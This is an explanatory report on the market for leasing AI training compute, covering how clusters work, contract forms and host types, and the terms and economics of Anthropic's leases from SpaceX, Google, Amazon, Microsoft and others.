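# Leasing training compute between AI developers: the market, control of the machines, and oversight

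## What does it mean to rent a training cluster?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, do much of their computing on machines that belong to someone else. They rent compute, which is processing capacity for AI work and requires specialised chips and the power, cooling and networking to support them. The company that owns or operates the machines is the host, and the developer that runs its own work on them is the tenant. Hosts range from general cloud companies to former bitcoin miners with a good electricity connection. Some hosts also develop their own AI models, and so compete with their tenants.

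Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October for its stock-market listing. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June the company had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. A lease may provide anything from an empty hall with a power line to a finished machine that the tenant reaches over a network connection, and the tenant's control over what happens inside varies greatly between the two.

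### Why the chips have to sit together

A training run is the long computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. The model is a set of weights, learned numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. A single chip would take too long to process the training data, so developers split the work across thousands of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, mostly made by Nvidia. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. At each step, every chip processes its share of a batch of data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others. This cycle repeats for weeks. Because every chip must wait for the exchange to finish, one slow chip or congested link can delay all the others.

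Training needs a cluster, meaning many AI chips on one fast network. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication between thousands of chips working on one job limited training more than peak chip speed did. The training software needed changes before it would scale reliably to 4,096 GPUs.

Meta has gone much further, with a network that joins more than 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings, described by Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*. A message to another rack in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one between two chips in the same rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building 30 times. Meta wrote its own communication software to cope with these delays, and cut the time per training step by up to 12 per cent. Heim, Fist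 and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wrote that training large systems requires physically co-located chips. Meta's chips still fit that description if "co-located" can mean on the same campus rather than in the same hall.

Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks, makes different demands from training. Each copy of the model fits on one machine or a modest group of them, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other. The priority is a quick reply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two also use electricity differently. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with sudden dips towards 20–25 per cent when they all pause to synchronise or save their progress. Power use for inference rises and falls with user demand, with daily and weekly peaks,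 and the operator cannot put off requests until later.

A tenant can rent inference capacity from several hosts in several places. But a big training run needs one large block of capacity at one site for the whole run, and few companies have such a block to rent out.

However, a cluster that can handle pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, can also serve customers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) advises planners to design for pre-training because it uses the most chips per job and places the strictest demands on the power supply. The term "training cluster" therefore describes what a machine can do, not necessarily what a tenant is using it for on a given day. Anthropic told investors that it treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes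 to R&D* calculated from the company's accounts that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, but Anthropic does not disclose how it was split among them.

### How much computing a cluster delivers

The size of a training run is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Four numbers are enough to estimate it:

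total FLOP = peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, a cluster of 100,000 such chips performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Legislators have used totals of this size as compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin.

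The share of peak is the uncertain number in the formula. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent in an example where 60,000 H100s run for 90 days to reach 10^26. (By the formula, that run would come to about 1.6 × 10^26, and reaching 10^26 would take about 57 days.) Mughees and colleagues say utilisation in training is often close to 80 per cent, but they seem to mean how heavily the chips are loaded. A chip can be busy most of the time and still do arithmetic at well under half the rate on its data sheet.

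Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter analysis from August 2026, cites an index that put an H100 at about $2.65 an hour on one-year terms in May 2026, up from $1.95 a year earlier. At $2.65 an hour, the 29-day run's roughly 69 million chip-hours would cost about $184 million. But chip contracts commonly last two or three years, not 29 days. In two years of steady use, the example cluster would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, enough for 25 runs of 10^26. Heim and colleagues call this total the tenant's "compute budget". The tenant may use it for one enormous run, many small ones or inference, so a host that knows only the size and length of the lease can work out the largest possible run but not how the tenant is using the chips.

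### The layers, and who owns them

A working cluster has at least six layers. The bottom layer is the land and power, including a substation, a grid connection and sometimes a gas plant. The second is the building, with cooling and backup power. The third is the chips, in servers connected by a network. The fourth is the operating staff, who replace failed parts and maintain the machines. The fifth is the cloud software that assigns machines to customers, keeps those customers separate from each other and meters their use. The top layer is the model developer, with its training code, data and weights.

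Google can provide all of these layers itself, but more often several companies share them. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, Crusoe built the site and sold 92.3 per cent of the joint venture that owns it to the real-estate arm of Blue Owl, an investment firm. Oracle took a 15-year lease, supplies and installs the chips, and runs its cloud on them. OpenAI is the user. Measured AI, the source for all of this, also shows that the company whose name is on the machines rarely owns the building that houses them.

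The contracts for each layer also last for different lengths of time. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power and facility contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom, which supplies it with Google-designed TPUs, last five. Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later. A building leased today will probably house several generations of hardware, and may well house several tenants.

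Guarantees can also move a company from one layer to another when something goes wrong. Nscale, which rents out chips, leases a site in Ward County, Texas, to supply Microsoft. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days.

### What each kind of contract hands over

Five forms of contract cover most of the market. They differ in who holds the chips and who runs the software on them.

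| Form | Who owns the chips | Who maintains the machines | Who runs the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a building and installing one's own chips | Tenant | Tenant or its contractor | Tenant |
| Leasing chips | Leasing company | Tenant or its contractor | Tenant |
| Renting dedicated machines | Host | Host | Tenant, with the host keeping some management tools |
| Buying managed cloud service | Host | Host | Host runs the system software, tenant runs the training code |
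| Taking reserved capacity from a reseller | Original host | Original host | Tenant runs the training code; the rest depends on the original contract |

Renting a building leaves the tenant with the most control and the most work. The landlord may supply a bare shell with power for the tenant to fit out, build the data centre with the tenant's money, or build it at its own expense. Firms that rent out chips are themselves tenants in such buildings, usually for 10 to 15 years, and developers have begun to sign leases directly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

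Chip leasing is mainly a way to pay for chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes one deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Such a company exists to own the chips and collect rent, so it needs no engineers on site. The tenant arranges space for the chips under a separate contract. Anthropic houses leased chips in dedicated facilities that other firms operate on its behalf.

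When a host leases dedicated machines, it owns the hardware, keeps it in its own data centre and gives one tenant exclusive use of it. The tenant installs its own software and is responsible for its own accounts and data, while the host manages physical security, firmware and the network. Heim and colleagues point out that the host also keeps the controls that grant and revoke access to the hardware. Large training tenants mostly want this arrangement, or something close to it, with thousands of connected chips reserved for years and not shared with other tenants.

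A managed cloud service adds software from the host that schedules jobs, handles storage and moves work off failed machines. This saves the tenant a lot of engineering, but the tenant's training code then runs inside a system that the host administers. Paying for access to a model the host has already trained is different, because the customer doesn't direct any machines.

In a resale, a company that has reserved capacity rents it to someone else, either because it doesn't need all of it or because it never meant to use it. The original host may then know the reseller but not the user. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, therefore suggest that hosts look into any sublessors.

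Egan and Heim also point out that a seller cannot take back a chip once it has exported it, but a host can restrict or shut off remote access at any point. This is the most important difference between these forms. A tenant with its own chips in a rented hall is close to the buyer's position, but a host can cut off a tenant that uses the host's machines, whatever the contract says.

A contract's title is a poor guide to the kind of arrangement it covers. SpaceX describes its deal to supply Anthropic with two clusters as a "cloud services agreement", which could mean either dedicated machines or a fully managed service. The form of the arrangement doesn't determine how the tenant pays, either. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the tenant owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

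### Who the hosts are

Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They have rented out computers for many years and also build AI models. Anthropic rents from all three, and it warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Rival developers with spare capacity are a newer kind of host. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, owns the Nvidia GPUs that it rents to Anthropic. Like Google, it competes with Anthropic, but it lacks Google's long record of keeping thousands of cloud customers, many of them competitors, satisfied.

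Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest with no other business. At the end of March 2026, it had $99.4 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver and leased essentially all of its 49 data centres. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, estimates that neoclouds build AI data centres for about half the cost per megawatt of a conventional cloud facility. Neoclouds generally do not develop frontier models, so a tenant has less reason to fear them as competitors. However, they depend heavily on a few customers. Microsoft alone accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

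Property and power companies supply the bottom layers. Many of them used to mine bitcoin, which left them with large grid connections and substations just as those became scarce. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, near Buffalo, was a coal plant, then a bitcoin mine, and is now becoming an AI campus.

These groups overlap, and companies move between them. IREN, another former miner, now sells compute directly, and one of its customers is Fluidstack, itself a neocloud. Google fits into almost every group. It rents cloud capacity to Anthropic, designs many of the chips that Anthropic leases through others, and guarantees Fluidstack's rent at sites where some of those chips are to run. It also owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic and sells models that compete with Claude.

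## Which AI developers rent clusters from one another, and on what terms?

Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX in the largest known lease between two competing AI developers. SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and with it the Grok models and two large clusters. Google, the start-up Reflection AI and the coding-tool company Cursor have also signed deals for SpaceX capacity. For years before these deals, developers had been renting from hyperscalers that build rival models.

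The table covers the main known deals in which the host also develops models. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the monthly fee is an average, calculated by dividing the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend by the number of months in the contract. Actual payments will rise as the hosts deliver more capacity.

| Tenant and host | Date | Chips | Power | Monthly fee | Runs to | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
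| Cursor from SpaceX | April 2026 | GPUs, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | SpaceX has since bought Cursor | Improving Grok and possibly developing joint models |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, first terms | May 2026 | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1; Colossus 2 share undisclosed | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Colossus 1: more capacity for Claude subscribers |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, amended terms | By October 2026 | Nvidia GPUs, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | 2029, month undisclosed | Part of a pool for all of Anthropic's work |
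| Google from SpaceX | June 2026 | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | Undisclosed | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | Reportedly a business product, Gemini Enterprise |
| Reflection AI from SpaceX | June 2026 | Nvidia GB300s, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | $150 million from July 2026 | End of 2029 | Probably training open models |
| Anthropic from Amazon | Term starts May 2026 | Trainium and others | Up to 5 GW | At least $0.9 billion on average | April 2036 | Training and running Claude |
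| Anthropic from Google | Term starts April 2026 | TPUs | 5 GW from 2027, jointly with Broadcom | At least $1.3 billion on average | July 2033 | Training and running Claude |
| Anthropic from Microsoft | Term starts November 2026 | Nvidia GPUs | Undisclosed | At least $0.6 billion on average | May 2033 | Undisclosed |

### Anthropic at Colossus

SpaceX's two clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had about 1 gigawatt of computing power between them in June 2026. SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on 3 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic announced the deal three days later. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes a lease of all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts available within the month. Musk wrote on X that he was willing to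 lease the site because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

Anthropic later moved into Colossus 2 as well. Its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced the extension in a post later in May, according to Verdict. At the time, SpaceX was using the same site to train Grok 5, a competitor to Anthropic's models.

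SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The original passage on Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), sets a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced rate in May and June 2026, but doesn't give the number of chips. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, added that the fee covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites, along with processors, storage and networking. If Colossus 1 holds about 220,000 of these GPUs, roughly 100,000 are at Colossus 2. Anthropic confirmed the monthly fee to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

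By October the lease was far bigger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June terms with those in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. At the full June rate, Anthropic would have paid about $44–46 billion over the whole term. It has now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At the start of September, a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times as *Anthropic seals US$35 billion cloud-computing deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* still valued the SpaceX deal at $45 billion, so the increase seems to have gone unnoticed for a while.

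It is unclear how many more chips the new fee buys. Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in Anthropic's account of its compute. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs. The actual number is probably lower, because newer chips usually rent for more.

The end date is also uncertain. The June terms ran to May 2029, while Anthropic's prospectus refers only to terms "extending into 2029". Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, at the disclosed rates, spending would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029. Either the companies have extended the lease by a few months, or Anthropic's "up to" figure includes billions of dollars it will never spend.

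SpaceX's accounts give some idea of what Anthropic has paid so far. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since its final June prospectus, but its third-quarter report attributes 34.5 per cent of revenue, about $5.03 billion, to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported on 29 October is Anthropic. The payments average $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October rates and consistent with SpaceX still adding capacity.

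The contracts are not public. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that its business did not depend on them, partly because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. Outsiders therefore have to rely on summaries that the two companies wrote months apart.

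Anthropic may rent more. At a conference on 18 November, Musk said the company was very likely to stay and wanted much more capacity, perhaps another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. That would be ten times what both Colossus clusters had in June, and no contract for it has appeared. Anthropic has also expressed interest in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit.

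### SpaceX's other tenants

Google signed its lease with SpaceX on 5 June 2026 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30.4 billion in all. Google leased this Nvidia hardware from a competitor even though it has its own TPUs.

Google may actually pay less. The New York Times put the amount at around $800 million a month, according to IBTimes UK. The contract allowed Google to take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee if SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery deadline, and $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs. The difference could be due to such a reduction or to a loose estimate by the newspaper's sources.

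Particle News describes the chips Google rents from SpaceX as "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. This suggests that Google wants to serve customers from SpaceX's machines until it has enough of its own. But Particle News is a news aggregator, and its one-line summary is weak evidence of how Google uses the 110,000 GPUs.

Reflection AI is a much smaller tenant. It is about two years old and develops open models, whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that Reflection will pay SpaceX $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion, for Nvidia's GB300 systems at Colossus 2. Reflection will most likely use them for training, since it has to train its models but users can run them on their own machines or somebody else's. Nvidia invested around $800 million in Reflection in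 2025, enough to cover a little over five months of rent.

Cursor's deal, made in April 2026, was the earliest of these and the least like an ordinary lease. SpaceX agreed to provide Cursor with GPU capacity, and the two companies were to work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and perhaps develop new ones. SpaceX expected Cursor's records of how programmers write and revise code to help with training. SpaceX also received an option to buy Cursor at a $60 billion valuation.

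If SpaceX had dropped the option, it would have owed Cursor, its tenant, $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion under the compute agreement. SpaceX went ahead with the purchase, so it now owns both Cursor and the machines Cursor uses. In its June filing, SpaceX links the Cursor deal directly to model development but gives no purpose for the Anthropic agreements.

SpaceX told investors that it expected to sign more contracts of this kind.

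### The talks with Meta

The New York Times reported on 17 July 2026 that Anthropic was discussing renting computing power from another rival, Meta, in a lease worth up to $10 billion over two years. Meta develops its own AI models and was planning capital spending of $125–145 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and other infrastructure. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had proposed the lease in June and would pay in monthly instalments, and that either company could leave early. CNA's *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that the talks were at an early stage and had become complicated because Meta did not have a business that sold computing power. A CNN source confirmed the talks but called the reported figures speculative.

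In May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that companies asked to buy compute from Meta "almost every week". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026), he said that Meta had refused so far because it expected to use the machines itself, but that selling capacity was an option if it had built too much.

Nothing made public by early December shows that Anthropic's talks with Meta led to a deal. Meta is not on the list of suppliers that Tom's Hardware compiled from Anthropic's October prospectus, or on Bloomberg's September list of Anthropic's recent cloud deals. Neither list rules out a lease, because the prospectus mentions other compute deals without describing them, and the smallest deal on Tom's Hardware's list is worth about $20 billion, twice the amount under discussion with Meta.

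Meta has been organising its computing as a business of its own. ABC Money's *Meta Infrastructure Head Santosh Janardhan to Depart in 2027* (2026) describes a new initiative called Meta Compute and says Dave Brown, who spent nearly 19 years at Amazon's cloud division, will be its chief technology officer. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity. If Meta does sell capacity, Anthropic would be an obvious customer.

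### Renting from the hyperscalers

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft last much longer than its lease from SpaceX. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, at least $114.5 billion with Google over just over seven, and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft over six and a half. Amazon is to supply up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026. Google and Broadcom are to supply another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Anthropic also plans to add more TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, which could cost another $125–150 billion.

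Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers together average about $2.8 billion a month over their terms. At full delivery, it would pay SpaceX more, $3.1 billion a month. This comparison somewhat exaggerates SpaceX's importance, since Anthropic can spend more than the minimums and leases many Google-designed chips through Broadcom. Still, Anthropic had no known lease from SpaceX before May 2026, and within a few months SpaceX had become one of its main suppliers.

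Tom's Hardware put the total value of the deals named in Anthropic's prospectus at about $782–807 billion. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which host compute for Anthropic and also compete with it, would receive about $390 billion of this, or nearly half. That share is rough because the SpaceX amount is a maximum and the other three are minimums. It also excludes anything Google may receive for the extra TPUs from 2028.

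Forlini notes that all three hyperscalers have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. In the published account of its own deal, SpaceX describes Anthropic only as a customer.

Most of Anthropic's other large contracts are with companies that don't compete with it in frontier models. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from Nscale at a data centre under development in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) gives the expected size as 460 megawatts and the price as $45 billion over six years. News of the $35 billion deal with Lambda, a neocloud, for a 350-megawatt site in Texas came about a week later. Anthropic's prospectus puts its total commitment to Lambda at about $41.3 billion. Nvidia makes the chips for the Texas project, owns a stake in Lambda and holds the lease on the building. Anthropic also has a $50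 billion agreement with Fluidstack.

OpenAI's arrangements have changed in a similar way. It trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, now develops its own models. More recently OpenAI has turned to Oracle, a cloud and software company that doesn't build frontier models. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for OpenAI, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March 2026 that the plan was on track, with projects in several places, including one near Detroit. The agreed capacity is more than four times that of SpaceX's two clusters in June 2026.

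### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to depend less on its competitors. In its prospectus, it introduced Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as the company setting up its own data centres. Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for the programme around 30 September 2026. The rent totals $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, and Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

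Other companies will find the land and power, secure the buildings and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside, much as in an ordinary chip lease. The data centres will therefore be Anthropic's own only in a loose sense. Anthropic would have more say over the machines than it has as a cloud customer, and it would no longer need a competitor's cloud to reach them. It would still rely on landlords, operators and leasing companies, and, where it leases TPUs, on chips that Google designed.

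It isn't clear how the $125.2 billion relates to the $161.2 billion of TPU leases with Broadcom in the same prospectus. Both sets of leases last five years and both totals exclude interest, so they may well overlap, and adding them could count the same chips twice.

Anthropic Direct will take years to replace much rented capacity. While planning it, Anthropic also agreed to more than double its monthly payments to SpaceX.

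### Training or serving customers?

When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 lease, the only purpose it gave was more capacity for Claude subscribers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference the same thing, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). That day Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limit for Claude Code, its programming tool. It also stopped lowering the limit at peak hours for some subscribers and raised the limits for developers who build on its Opus models.

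The new limits took effect at once, but the Colossus chips were due to arrive over the following month. Anthropic must therefore have expected to handle at least some of the extra demand with machines it already had. It could free some of those machines for subscribers by moving research jobs to the new cluster, so a lease can relieve customer limits even if the leased chips serve no customers directly.

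Forlini reports that Anthropic took years to develop a system that distributes work among different kinds of chips at different cloud providers. This fits the company's description of its compute as a single shared resource. The stated purpose of a lease is therefore a weak guide to how the machines will be used six months later.

Across the whole pool, the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, so the smaller share for customers doesn't mean that it served them less.

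These percentages are weak evidence of how Anthropic uses Colossus. The SpaceX lease began in May, so it affected only the last two months of the accounts, and at a reduced fee. Anthropic also publishes no breakdown by host. The company-wide figures would look the same if Anthropic used Colossus only to answer subscribers' questions and did most of its training at Amazon and Google, or the reverse.

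The evidence is better for the hyperscalers. Anthropic states that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic gets Trainium through Amazon, so at least some work on new Claude models almost certainly happens on a competitor's machines. Anthropic has also announced that the Amazon deal includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. For the Lambda deal, a source told The Wall Street Journal only that the chips would help meet growing demand for Claude, which could describe almost any use of them.

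Colossus 1 is big enough for training. If its 220,000 GPUs were only as fast as Nvidia's H100, and one job could use all of them at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. SpaceX's description of the lease mentions no limit on what Anthropic may do with the chips, so Anthropic could presumably switch them from serving customers to a training run, and back again, without a new agreement.

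## Why would a developer rent capacity to a competitor?

An AI chip costs its owner almost as much when it sits idle as when it works, because the owner has already paid for it and it loses value as faster chips come out. A developer with its own cluster can use each hour of chip time on its own models or rent it out. Renting it out makes sense if the rent, minus the extra cost of serving a tenant and any business lost to a stronger rival, is more than the developer expects to earn by using the chip for its own models.

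Those expected earnings are hard to estimate, because a training run brings in nothing until the model is finished and customers pay for it. They also vary across a developer's chips. A developer may need its first 100,000 chips to train a new model at all, but use the last 100,000 only to shorten the queue for experiments. It can therefore rent out part of its cluster even if it believes that models are a better business than renting.

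A rough comparison suggests that SpaceX earns far more per gigawatt by leasing computing capacity than by using it. In the first quarter of 2026, before the Anthropic lease, SpaceX reported revenue of $818 million for its AI division, including advertising on the social network X. That is about $3.3 billion a year from clusters of roughly 1 gigawatt. *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus by the investor robonomics, estimates that Anthropic's June terms bring in about $25 billion a year per gigawatt, more than seven times as much. The comparison understates Grok's earning potential, because many of the chips were training models that SpaceX had not yet begun to sell. Still, Grok's future earnings would have to be very large to close the gap.

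### Price per GPU-hour

A month has about 730 hours, so the published fees give a price for each hour of each chip:

price per GPU-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of GPUs × 730)

Under the June terms, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google pays the same host $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU-hour, so it seems to be paying more than twice Anthropic's hourly rate.

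Much of the difference probably comes from the age of the chips. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The GB200 is from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. If Anthropic's other 105,000 or so GPUs, at Colossus 2, are also Blackwells, it rents about 200,000 older chips and 125,000 newer ones. If the older chips rent for $2.65 an hour, the H100 index price in May, the newer ones would cost about $9.46 an hour. The mix of chips would then explain roughly two-thirds of the gap with Google. The true share is likely to be smaller, since H200s usually rent for more than H100s.

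The two fees also cover different storage, memory and networking, and the chip counts may not be comparable. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" with two GPUs. If SpaceX counted each superchip as one GPU in the Google deal, the price per GPU would be only $5.73.

Market prices have the same problem. CoreWeave lists a four-GPU GB200 system at $42 an hour, or $10.50 per GPU, according to robonomics. Spheron charges $9.08 an hour for a GB200 superchip, or $4.54 per GPU if that price covers both GPUs. Either way, Google's rate is at or above what customers pay for chips without a commitment, although long contracts are normally cheaper. One explanation is that Google is paying for flexibility as well as chips, since it can leave on 90 days' notice from the end of 2026. It also gets a very large number of them from one host.

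### How long the rent takes to cover the cost

Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, estimated that SpaceX could recover the cost of building its clusters in about 18 months. (A REIT is a company that owns property and earns its income from rent.) Alderson put that cost at about $40 billion, and the June rates for Anthropic and Google add up to $2.17 billion a month.

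The $40 billion figure is plausible. robonomics cites the fund manager ARK's estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, and SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Multiplying the two gives about $41 billion. Alderson compares the rent from some of the chips with the cost of all of them, so the rented chips alone should pay for themselves sooner. robonomics estimates that Anthropic's share draws about 590 megawatts. At ARK's rate, that share would have cost $17 billion, or about 14 months of Anthropic's rent.

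Alderson acknowledges leaving out running costs and depreciation, the gradual loss in the chips' value. Electricity makes little difference. Alderson calculates that 300 megawatts would cost about $160 million a year from the Tennessee grid, or $90 million in gas for SpaceX's own turbines, while Anthropic pays $15 billion a year. Anthropic's fee also covers chips at Colossus 2, so the full power bill is perhaps twice as high, or about 2 per cent of the rent at grid prices.

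SpaceX was already paying most of the costs of staff, repairs and interest before it had tenants. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its AI division's revenue rose by $1.74 billion, nearly all of it from the new leases. The division's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, rose by $1.76 billion, so nearly all the rent was extra profit by that measure. After depreciation and the other excluded costs, the division still lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter.

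Adding depreciation to Alderson's 18-month payback estimate would count the chips twice, because their purchase price is already in the $40 billion. Depreciation matters to SpaceX after the rent has covered that original cost, when any profit depends on what two- or three-year-old chips can still earn. Alderson expects even H100s to be very useful by then, and the rise in H100 rents over the year to May 2026 supports this.

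The bigger uncertainty is whether the tenants will stay for 18 months. Under the June terms, Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so SpaceX could count on only about six months of rent. SiliconANGLE reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter were worth $14.1 billion in contracted sales. If the Anthropic, Google and Reflection leases all ran to their end dates, they would bring in about $80 billion. The $14.1 billion, about a third of the build cost, is close to what the tenants would owe before they could first leave, so SpaceX probably counted only that rent.

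Anthropic has since agreed to pay far more, but SpaceX has also had to supply more chips, at a cost it has not disclosed. The new fee therefore can't simply replace the old one in Alderson's calculation.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* gives a payback time of less than a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the prospectus. ARK's estimate works out to $29 million per megawatt, so the lower figure almost certainly excludes the chips, which are the most expensive part.

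### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to internal documents described in TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The Mirae report gives a utilisation of just 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google. These numbers probably measure different things. If half the chips were in use and each ran at 22 per cent of its peak speed, both would be correct.

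Mirae blames the mixture of chips, saying that a GB200 training alongside H100s spends much of its time waiting for them. Inference avoids this problem because each copy of a model can run on one type of chip. Musk's company had trained models on the cluster before moving to Colossus 2, and 150,000 H100s alone would make a very large uniform cluster, so the Tom's Hardware headline that SpaceX couldn't train Grok there overstates the problem.

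Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, gives another technical reason, citing people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three data-centre campuses at once, but ran into delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and the other two. This helps to explain why it gave up the whole site, since Colossus 1 was worth less to SpaceX if it couldn't join the larger cluster, but a tenant didn't need that link.

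SpaceX also had a financial reason to sign tenants quickly. It agreed to the Anthropic and Google leases in the six weeks before its shares began trading in June. Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5–6 billion a year, about as much as xAI was losing. Alderson suspects that the listing was part of the motive. He notes that Google, as a large shareholder in SpaceX, stood to gain from a higher valuation. He also suggests that Musk, who was in a legal battle with OpenAI, may have wanted to help one of its main competitors.

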